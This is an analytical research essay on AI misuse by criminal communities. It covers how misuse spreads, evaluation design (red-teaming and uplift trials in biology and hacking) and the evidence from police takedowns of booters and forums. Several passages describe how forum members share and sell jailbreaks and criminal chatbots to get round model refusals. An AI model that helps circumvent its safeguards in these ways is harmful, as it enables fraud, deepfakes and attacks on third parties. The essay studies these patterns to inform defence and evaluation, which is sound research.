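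When p exceeds q, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn give blockbuster films as an example in *The Bass Model*. A nudify app that advertised heavily to people who never discussed it might follow the same curve, so an early decline in new users would not show that the app had failed.

### What a new model changes

A new AI model can raise both p and q, so they don't separate the model's influence from the community's. It can raise p because an easier tool lets more people start alone and its release brings news coverage. It can also raise q because its results are more impressive when someone posts them and members can explain it in fewer steps.

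A 1994 extension of the Bass model accounts for price cuts and advertising by multiplying the whole adoption rate by a factor for marketing effort, according to Lilien and colleagues. If an AI model release had the same effect as permanently doubling that factor, both p (outside influence) and q (peer influence) would double, and adoption would peak after 4.5 periods instead of 9. Observers might credit the release with the whole surge that followed, even though 91% of adopters would still have come in through peers, as before.

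The Bass model also simplifies in ways that matter for crime. It assumes that anyone can meet anyone else, which isn't true in vetted forums and private groups. It counts a person who tried one jailbreak the same as a daily user. It also treats all peer influence as encouragement, but members of the hacking forums often warned each other that criminal chatbots were scams or police traps. Lilien and colleagues mention later versions that include negative word of mouth, which would suit hacking forums better.

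### Telling influence from similarity

A few months of adoption figures are enough to estimate p and q. Lilien and colleagues put the minimum at four observations. But even a perfect fit does not show that adopters influenced one another.

Van den Bulte and Stremersch, in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, point out that differences in people's readiness to adopt can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, as social contagion can. Imagine that image generators become slightly easier to use every month, and that each person starts as soon as the software is easy enough for them. A few experts start early, most people start in the middle, and the least skilled start last. Total adoption then follows an S-shaped curve even though no one has influenced anyone else. The curve would look like the effect of a community, even though the improving model had caused all of it.

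Records of who talked to whom can show whether people adopt a practice after their contacts do, but usually not whether the contacts influenced them. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) explains why, starting from the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. The two might also have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the taste for thrills behind it might lead them both to jump. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing.

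Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. If Joey jumps off a bridge, he probably likes thrills, and his friend Ian probably does too, which makes Ian more likely to jump later. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never noticed it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when the shared trait is unobserved, no amount of such data can separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions.

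On a carding forum, the unobserved trait might be impatience or a need for money. Two members who trade messages and then both start using a chatbot may have had the same reason to try it. Researchers can compare people with similar recorded traits, but this removes the problem only if the records cover every relevant trait. One study that Shalizi and Thomas discuss matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics and could still have missed a relevant one. Medeiros and colleagues seldom had even a username for the people they studied on 4chan.

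Checking the direction of influence does not solve the problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, so some researchers have treated a difference in that direction as a sign of influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the difference still pointed the way that real influence would.

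Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of copying to people's own traits. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas randomly assigned simulated people one of two options, then had them copy their neighbours, who tended to be of the same social type. Over time, each type came to favour a different option, although neither option suited either type better. Expert hackers who mostly talk to other experts could settle on a tool in the same way, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the tool suits skilled people.

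### News and missing failures

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term environmental confounding for cases in which people who know each other are also exposed to the same outside events. News about AI can be such an event. Hughes and colleagues found a burst of threads mentioning ChatGPT after its release and a rise in discussion of Gemini after Google released version 1.5. Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier evidence that activity on technical forums jumped after press coverage of DeepNude, an early nudify app. Members who started posting in the same week may have learned from each other or read the same article.

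Failures are also missing from most of the data. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts based on past products are too optimistic, because those products were successful and researchers know little about how failed ones sold. Data on misuse has the same gap, because researchers don't study practices that never caught on, and a person who tried one and gave up has little reason to post about it.

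Most of the criminal AI products that Dupont and colleagues found in forum threads never became well known, so studying them would partly correct the bias towards successful products. Researchers could follow every product from its first advert, including those that disappeared, and compare the obscure ones with WormGPT. The case for capability would gain support if the successful products ran on better models, and the case for communities would gain support if they ran on the same models but their sellers were more trusted.

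### Natural experiments that would help

The best evidence would come from an event that changed the model or the community but not both. Researchers would need data from before the event and an unaffected comparison group. Model releases are poor candidates because they change both. Police takedowns of forums are somewhat better, but they also frighten members, so crime could fall afterwards because members are afraid rather than because they can no longer learn from the forum.

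Unplanned outages avoid some of these problems. When 4chan went offline from 14 to 25 April 2025, its users still had their models and LoRAs, and Civitai had not yet removed models of real people. If Civitai still has its daily download figures, they would show whether downloads of those models fell while the 4chan threads were unavailable and recovered afterwards. A fall would be good evidence that the threads were sending people to the models. No change would be less informative, because users could have waited 11 days or asked elsewhere.

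Civitai removed these models in May 2025, which changed the supply of tools while the 4chan community stayed in place. Medeiros and colleagues collected their threads from an archive website, so researchers may still be able to recover the missing baseline. Adding threads from January to May would show whether that summer's rise in mentions of models and LoRAs was unusual.

X's decision on 8 January 2026 to limit Grok's image generation to paying users might make it possible to separate the effects of access and imitation. For the next six days, paying users could generate the same images as before, but they saw fewer altered photos from other people. If their own requests also fell, imitation was probably part of the reason for the surge. The public outcry could also explain a fall, since some paying users may have stopped out of shame or fear of a ban.

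Researchers could also test the effect of promotion by comparing the nudify app that ended its referral credits with its rivals, if the companies ever release their customer numbers.

To study the model's share, researchers could use OpenAI's retirement of two old models in January 2024, which stopped three criminal chatbots from working. Customers lost the chatbots but still had access to the same forums. Some probably bought another chatbot, and others may have returned to ready-made scripts or given up. Customers of chatbots that ran on other models would be a natural comparison group.

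Researchers could also learn more from existing records, without a new event. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method that compares a subject's friend with a third person who is just as similar to the subject but could not have influenced the behaviour in question. On 4chan, researchers could compare contact with educators to contact with equally active members who only joked and chatted. If both kinds of contact predicted equally well who would start making images, the educators' teaching probably added little, and contact with them was mainly a sign that someone was already keen.

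Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly splitting a network into random halves and testing whether the past behaviour of one half predicts the later behaviour of the other. They warn that the test may rarely detect an effect, and a news story that reached both halves could still look like influence. Hacking forums would suit this test better than 4chan because their members often keep a username for years.

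## Designing misuse evaluations that account for communities

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone cause harm. Companies usually run these evaluations in the days or weeks before a release, when nobody outside the company has written a guide to the model, altered it or shared a prompt that works on it. Most of the tests also leave out other people. As a result, even a good test of the model can be a poor guide to what a forum member will do with it.

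### Four kinds of test

Evaluators mostly choose between four methods:

- In a question set, the model answers written questions and software marks the answers. On one set about practical problems in virology, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties in 2025.
- In an automated task run, the model works through a task by itself, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable computer.
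- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and judge how useful it is.
- In an uplift trial, researchers give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare their results.

Only the uplift trial has a comparison group, so only it measures uplift directly. Companies often combine the methods. In April 2026, Anthropic tested the biological risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated evaluations.

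Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was concerned its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift" in biology without extra precautions. Official conclusions from the second half of 2026 mostly do not address novice uplift. Anthropic came closest to addressing it in September, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Someone with a basic technical background is not quite a novice, and the conclusion does not specify whether that person works alone or with others.

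A model reaches OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when someone gives it only a goal. This level does not depend on the user's skill, so anyone with access to such a model could do the technical part of an attack without a community.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested models rather than novices. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to carry out a design task from start to finish.

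### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to test novices in a real biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off.

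Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together simulated the work of producing a virus but used harmless materials. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the people who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

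The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

| Outcome | Model and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), p = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25, p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28, p = 0.025 |
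| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, but the trial could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation from the nine successes gives a range from a success rate 9 percentage points lower with a model to one 6 points higher.

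The secondary results slightly favoured the models. Success rates were higher with a model on four of the five tasks, but not significantly. Model users succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers added the analysis that produced the estimate for a typical task after seeing how few people had succeeded. By that estimate, a large average effect is unlikely, at least for those models and users.

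Participants did not always use the models well. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between week two and the last week, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

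Hong and colleagues deliberately kept the novices isolated. Participants in both groups could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, chat and messaging. Both groups could therefore use guides that communities had already published, but neither had a mentor. The study is a reasonable test of a person working alone, but it can't show how much the same models would have helped someone with an experienced friend.

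The result still changed expectations. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without a model and 27% with one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

### Bad advice as well as missing skill

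*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to test whether the novices failed because nobody had shown them how to work in a laboratory.

In one task, many model users failed because they used the wrong combination of materials, and choosing materials was a first step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis made this look like a failure of hands-on skill, because 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many had also requested wrong materials, however, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people in a position to succeed, and 12 of them (41%) did, compared with 21% of the original 56.

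The earlier models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. An experienced colleague might also have spotted the wrong materials at once. For this step, a mentor and a better model would probably have been substitutes for each other.

Other skills depend more on practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that beginners learn basic manual techniques within days with supervision and within weeks without it. That fits the trial, in which more than half of the people without a model or a mentor learned to grow cells. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues also describe communal tacit knowledge, which exists only in the coordinated work of a group and so can't be measured by a trial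 of people working alone.

### Newer trials in biology and hacking

Models helped much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

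This is a strong positive result, but it comes from an unusual group. Ten people without a scientific background did the written sets, and some of the 57 had experience testing models or writing prompts. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. Better prompts might have closed some of that gap, and communities can easily share prompts.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran the main hacking trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). All 157 participants attempted simulated attacks, half of them with access to AI models. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest, model access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically skilled participants, but the estimates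 of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave them some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to continue, both of which newcomers also get from forums. Half of the people with access to models ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A forum member with a working jailbreak might have avoided that delay.

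These results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers operated it themselves instead of recruiting novices, though their simple prompts required no real knowledge of hacking. A bigger weakness of the test is that nobody was defending the target computers.

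There is still little evidence on novices who use agents. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one novice through hacking competitions and suggested that an agent could shorten the learning period. A single case can show that this is possible, but not how common it is.

AI agents may help some teams more than others. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day competition that the training company Hack The Box ran for 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of the pattern in the British trial. But the agents were not randomly assigned, so the experienced teams that used them may already have been better.

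| Study | Participants | Help from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology, 2025 | 153 novices | Could read forums, could not ask anyone |
| Biology on a computer | 57 novices | No comparison with human help |
| Simulated hacking, 2025–26 | 157 people of mixed skill | Not stated in the published summary |
| Same hacking challenges, 2026 | An AI agent with researchers in charge | No novices took part |
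| Hacking competition | 1,078 teams | Teammates, but no random assignment |

None of these studies randomly varied both the model and the human help, so none can show whether the two are complements or substitutes.

### Lone novices and expert testers

A trial with lone novices can badly understate what a model adds inside a community. In the invented know-how crime used earlier to divide credit between communities and model capability, testing only lone novices would show an uplift of 4 points. If most real offenders belonged to forums, the true uplift would be close to 20 points.

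A trial can also overstate a model's effect on a community. Members of hacking forums already had ready-made scripts, so a coding model added little for them, but it could add more for trial participants who had never seen such a script.

Expert red-teaming tends to overstate what ordinary offenders can achieve, because many beginners do not know what to ask or do not notice when an answer is wrong. Such testing shows what information the model contains, but gives only indirect evidence of how many people could use that information.

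Expert testing can also understate the risk, because a few specialists cannot try everything that thousands of users will. In a review of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objected that the tests may have involved fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Users also build software around a model after its release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such software can make a system more capable than the bare model and provide help that the bare model would refuse.

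### A trial with four arms

A better design would randomly assign novices to one of four groups: no help beyond the ordinary internet, a model, human help, or both a model and human help. The invented rates for the know-how crime show how many people such a trial would need.

| | No human help | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 2% | 20% |
| Model | 6% | 40% |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, or how much more the model adds for people who also have human help:

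interaction = (40 − 20) − (6 − 2) = 16 points

A positive interaction means that the model and the human help are complements, and a negative one means that they are substitutes. For an 80% chance of detecting the 16 points at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σp(1 − p) / 0.16² ≈ 7.85 × 0.476 / 0.0256 ≈ 146 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the sum combines the variability of the four success rates. The trial would need 584 people in total, nearly four times as many as the laboratory trial.

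The same 584 people would also allow simpler comparisons, though some would work much better than others.

| Comparison | Success rates | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a model without human help | 2% and 6% | About 42% |
| Adding a model with human help | 20% and 40% | About 97% |
| Adding human help without a model | 2% and 20% | Over 99% |
| Adding human help with a model | 6% and 40% | Over 99% |

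At these rates, a two-arm trial of lone novices would probably show no significant uplift from the model, but a trial of the same size with mentors almost certainly would. The percentages are approximate, particularly in the first row, because 2% of 146 is only about three people.

A smaller interaction would be much harder to detect. If both kinds of help together brought success 32% of the time, the interaction would be 8 points and each arm would need more than 550 people. The researchers would also have to commit to measuring the interaction in percentage points before seeing the results, because logistic regression, the standard method for outcomes like these, compares odds instead. In this example, the AI model multiplies the odds of success by about 3.1 without human help and by about 2.7 with it, so the same data would suggest that the two kinds of help are slight substitutes for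 each other.

Mentors create another complication, because a good one raises the results of everyone they teach. Ten learners who share a mentor therefore provide less information than ten independent people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of learners per mentor and ρ is how strongly their results resemble each other. With ten learners each and a ρ of 0.05, the two arms with human help would need about 212 people each instead of 146.

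METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the laboratory trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. A trial with four times as many participants might cost around $7 million if costs grew in proportion, though many of them are fixed. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. A similar trial of hacking would need no laboratory and could be much cheaper.

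### Stand-ins for criminal mentors

Since researchers can't hire a carder to teach participants, they could hire vetted experts to answer questions by text message. They could also choose tasks that need the same skills but hurt nobody. The laboratory trial used harmless materials, and hacking trials use isolated computers that nobody depends on. Researchers could study the know-how behind sexual deepfakes by having participants adapt an image model to draw a particular teapot. For fraud, participants could persuade informed volunteers to install a harmless app, as in the romance-baiting experiment.

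The expert would probably be too helpful, since real forum members often ignore, mislead or cheat beginners. A trial could use forum archives to set how often the expert replies, how long the replies take and how many are wrong. Participants would have to agree beforehand to receive some bad advice. Researchers could also give a separate group a patient, reliable expert to show how much the quality of the help matters.

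A trial that combines guides, mentors and teammates in one "human help" arm needs some way to separate their effects. If only the guides mattered, a trial that supplied all three would wrongly attribute some of their effect to the mentors. A cheaper first trial could compare access to a collection of guides with no guides and leave mentoring for a later trial.

Even a perfect trial could not measure recruitment, because everyone in it has already agreed to attempt the task and the researchers pay them to keep coming. Researchers could still measure whether human help keeps people from giving up by letting participants stop at any time without losing pay and comparing how long they persisted with and without it.

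### Measures outside the laboratory

Some effects of a community show up only after a model is released. One possible measure is the time from release to the first working guide to misusing the model. A guide should count as working only when a second person reports success with it, because authors exaggerate. If no working guide has appeared, researchers should record the wait so far instead of dropping the model from the data.

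A short wait could mean that the model is easy to misuse or that the community is eager. Comparing different communities' waits for the same model, or one community's waits for different models, would help to separate these explanations. A missing guide is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody has succeeded or that, as with Grok, nobody needs instructions.

Hughes and colleagues also suggested tracking prices. A falling price can have more than one cause, so researchers would also need the number of sales. If customers can now make the product themselves, price and sales should both fall. If more sellers are competing for the same customers, the price should fall while sales rise. This test is imperfect because weaker safeguards also reduce sellers' costs and so can lower prices. Advertised prices are also poor data, since some sellers never deliver.

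AI companies could try every publicly shared jailbreak each day on a fixed set of test requests and record the share of days on which at least one works. This would be a better measure of what a forum member can do than how long each jailbreak lasts, because a short life matters little to users if someone posts a replacement the next morning. The measure would be meaningless for open-weight models, because old jailbreaks keep working on them.

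Evaluators should also repeat their tests after release. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR proposes a separate series of trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Participants in each repeat could use the harmless prompts, guides and add-on software that people had published since the release. If the company had not changed the model, the difference from the first result would show how much more users had learned to get out of it. Between trials, researchers could cheaply ask each new model the questions that novices asked in 2025 and check the answers.

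### Whether to test the worst case instead

Some people would object that novices, whether alone or in groups, are the wrong people to study. A single successful attack with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, and the first person to manage one will probably be an expert. They would argue that evaluators should remove the safeguards, give the model to the most skilled people available and see what they can achieve. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a conclusion that a trial of undergraduates could not have supported.

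The objection is largely right for weapons of mass destruction. It is also right for open-weight releases, because a company can strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model after a bad result but cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. But the worst case usually involves a group, as with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, rather than one expert with a chatbot. A serious attacker would look for helpers with the skills the model lacked, so a worst-case test should include a team. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run than trials with novices, and recommends starting pilots now.

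The damage from fraud and sexual deepfakes depends on how many people succeed, so the worst case is the wrong thing to measure. In a hypothetical example, one model raises the success rate of 100 experts from 50% to 60%, and another raises the success rate of 10,000 novices from 1% to 3%. An expert tester would find the first model far more impressive, but it adds 10 successful offenders while the second adds 200.

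## Choosing between model safeguards and action against communities

AI companies can make their models harder to misuse. Police, website owners and payment firms can make it harder for people to learn misuse from each other or buy tools for it. No published study appears to have compared the two approaches on the same kind of AI misuse. The best measurements of the effects of action against a criminal community come from an older trade, in which people pay to knock websites and gamers offline.

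### How imperfect safeguards can work

Hughes and colleagues found on the hacking forums that safeguards add work and cost even for people who can get past them. This may make schemes that earn little unprofitable. Suppose a fraudster earns $200 a week from AI-written messages, and finding a working jailbreak takes him ten hours, which he values at $15 each. If each jailbreak lasts a week, he comes out $50 ahead, but if it lasts only half a week, he needs two and loses $100.

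Short-lived jailbreaks also make poor teaching material, because a guide may be out of date before many people have read it. Safeguards can therefore make it harder for a community to teach misuse, as well as making the model less useful for it.

The friction argument is incomplete because one person can find a jailbreak and sell it to many others. If 100 subscribers split the $150 of work, each pays $1.50. When a model refuses more often, people seeking to misuse it may simply turn to the sellers of criminal chatbots. The cost of getting around account bans and usage limits is harder to share, since it rises with every extra account. Forum members did ask for help evading bans on AI services, as earlier members had for social media.

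Friction is much weaker for open-weight models. Once one person removes a model's safeguards, anyone can copy the altered file. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the leading closed ones, safeguards on a new hosted model may delay a new kind of misuse by only months. That delay is still worthwhile if potential victims and their defenders use it to prepare. Hughes and colleagues also accept that safeguards can't stop motivated specialists, who have the time and skill to retrain a model or combine several tools.

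The evidence for friction is mainly what forum members wrote about their difficulties. Nobody has measured how many crimes safeguards prevented.

### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters are websites that sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to customers with little technical skill. Like nudify apps, they deliver a finished result. Some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt a school exam or disconnect an opponent from an online game. Booters are also unusually easy to study, because researchers can run honeypots, decoy servers that record an attack when a booter tries to bounce traffic off them.

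In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used five years of honeypot records and the attack totals that booters displayed on their own websites. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays. Attacks dropped well below the expected level five times, each around a known event.

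| Event | Drop in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
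| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the drop by its duration. By this measure, the FBI's operation prevented about 6% of a year's attacks.

The closure on HackForums is the closest thing in the table to action against a community. The forum's owner shut the section after talking to an FBI agent by phone. Customers had used it to find booters, compare them and share advice. Some moved to a replacement forum, which had almost 800 members when it closed in April 2018. The closure had the longest effect of the five, but it may not have caused all of that effect. In early December 2016, within those 13 weeks, police in several countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter customers and questioned and cautioned 101.

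The study had no control group, and the researchers looked first for dips in attacks and then for events to explain them. With so many arrests and court cases to choose from, some dips could match an event by chance. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After Dutch police led the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, presumably in revenge, while attacks on most of the other countries studied fell.

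*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) independently examined the effect of the FBI operation, using five months of traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange point where networks connect. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned under a new domain name.

American, British and Dutch police tried again on a larger scale in 2022. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results using two honeypot networks, attack alerts from the network company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own attack totals. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, which included testing and ranking the booters beforehand.

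| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost their domains | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40% for about six weeks | No clear effect |

Even the estimated effect of the first wave may be too high, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. The second wave mostly hit operators who had already come back once, so their return was unsurprising. Many were also better prepared by then.

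The returning booters lost most of their customers, with visits to their new addresses 80% to 90% below the old level, yet the total number of attacks recovered. Those customers may have found other booters, or new customers may have replaced them. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. Police who judged the operation by the number of closed sites, or by visits to them, would have greatly overestimated its effect on victims.

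A seller of criminal chatbots could probably return just as quickly, since the seller would need only a new website and another copy of an open-weight model. Taking down the seller would not affect customers who already run a model at home.

### Closing a whole forum

Kiwi Farms is the largest and longest-running online harassment forum. In August 2022, a Canadian trans activist whom its members had harassed started a campaign to drive it offline. Cloudflare, which shields websites from DDoS attacks, dropped the forum on 3 September, and other companies followed. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) uses the forum's entire public record, more than 10 million posts, to compare activity before and after the disruption.

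The forum was completely offline for a week in September and another in October. Members moved to its Telegram channels, then went back when it returned. By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members were still active. The researchers found no significant move to the forum's main rival.

If a forum for AI misuse followed this pattern, it would lose many potential learners but keep a good number of teachers. Acting against the forum could therefore be worthwhile for deepfakes or simple fraud, where the damage depends on how many people take part. It would help less against a small group of skilled hackers. The study measured posts and visits, so it can't show whether victims of the forum it examined were harassed less.

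Publicity worked against the campaign at first. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision, and many newcomers joined the forum. Their posts became more toxic over their first few weeks. The campaigners lost interest once the forum seemed dead. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that court orders against one service provider after another would probably not work unless the authorities could also arrest or deter the people who keep a forum running.

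Evidence on crime forums is thinner. After the FBI seized RaidForums in 2022, three successors appeared, including BreachForums. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (2019) examined discussion around the 2017 closure of two online black markets, AlphaBay and Hansa. Posts about a third market, Dream Market, peaked a week after Hansa closed, which suggests that users had moved there. An earlier police operation against drug markets, which Collier and colleagues cite, reduced the number of active dealers for around two months. None of this research measured whether fewer people learned to commit crimes.

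### Teachers, suppliers and trust

Banning individual teachers is less disruptive than closing a forum, but it requires identifying them. If 4chan had permanently banned the ten most prominent named users in the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, 92% of the visible teaching would have remained.

The sites that host teaching material are easier to find. Many guides are collections of links and instructions on text-hosting sites, while the models and LoRAs are stored on file-sharing or model-hosting services. A host that deletes a popular guide can block many beginners at once. But members sometimes recover deleted material from web archives, and one company's rules don't bind the others. After Civitai removed content depicting real people, members searched for new hosts.

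Payments may be a better target, at least for commercial services. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably stayed profitable, though, until police arrested its operators. Payment companies would have less influence over sellers of criminal chatbots, who often take cryptocurrency already, than over nudify apps that accept ordinary cards. Services can also stop rewarding people who promote them, as one nudify app did when it ended its referral credits.

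Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the British law on manuals makes instruction a crime, which gives police grounds to act before anyone finds an image. The deterrent effect of such a law is doubtful. Collier and colleagues found that news of prosecutions and sentences had no consistent effect on attacks, and members of an anonymous forum may reasonably think nobody will identify them.

In slides about the research, Collier and colleagues suggested targeting the people who manage booters' servers. These managers have moderate technical skills, and their work is tedious and brings little status, so they might be easier to deter than the owners. The same could be true of the people who keep criminal chatbots online. However, AI agents are getting better at this kind of administration and could make the managers less important.

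Police can also make members trust each other less. Before the seizures of December 2022, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters, where people who registered saw a warning instead of an attack. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that the larger aim was to make customers worry that the next site they tried might belong to the police. Herley and Florêncio described cheats on carding channels as a tax on every deal, and the NCA's fake sites added to that tax.

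The fake sites received 7,001 visits in two months but had little traffic about a week after their peak. The NCA revealed them in March 2023. HackForums members warned each other about the traps and seemed more afraid of arrest than they had five years earlier. Vu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fake sites from that of the seizures and arrests. Hacking forum members already suspect that some criminal chatbots are traps, so police might not need many fake ones to maintain that suspicion.

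### Warnings and legal work

The most encouraging result from the booter research concerns an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds in total. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google adverts to warn young people in Britain who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American internet addresses, setting both series to 100 in June 2016. The slope of the British trend line fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the advertising campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Attacks on British addresses began to grow again within a few months of the last advert. The researchers think the adverts mainly kept new customers away by correcting a common belief that booters were more or less legal.

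The data show where the victims were but not who attacked them, although many attacks were probably between gamers in the same country. A British court sentenced a 19-year-old over vDOS just before the campaign began, which may also have contributed. Similar adverts by police elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

An AI company could show the same sort of warning whenever its chatbot refuses a request, and the warning would reach people who had never visited a forum. It would probably work best on people who don't know that what they want is illegal, such as a pupil trying to make a fake nude of a classmate. Members of the 4chan threads already knew about the TAKE IT DOWN Act and mostly dismissed it.

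Police have also given warnings in person. After someone leaked the customer database of the booter LizardStresser in 2015, British police arrested six customers and visited about 50 other registered users. Those visits came before the period the statistical model covers, and later ones took place alongside arrests and takedowns, so there is no separate estimate of the effect of visits.

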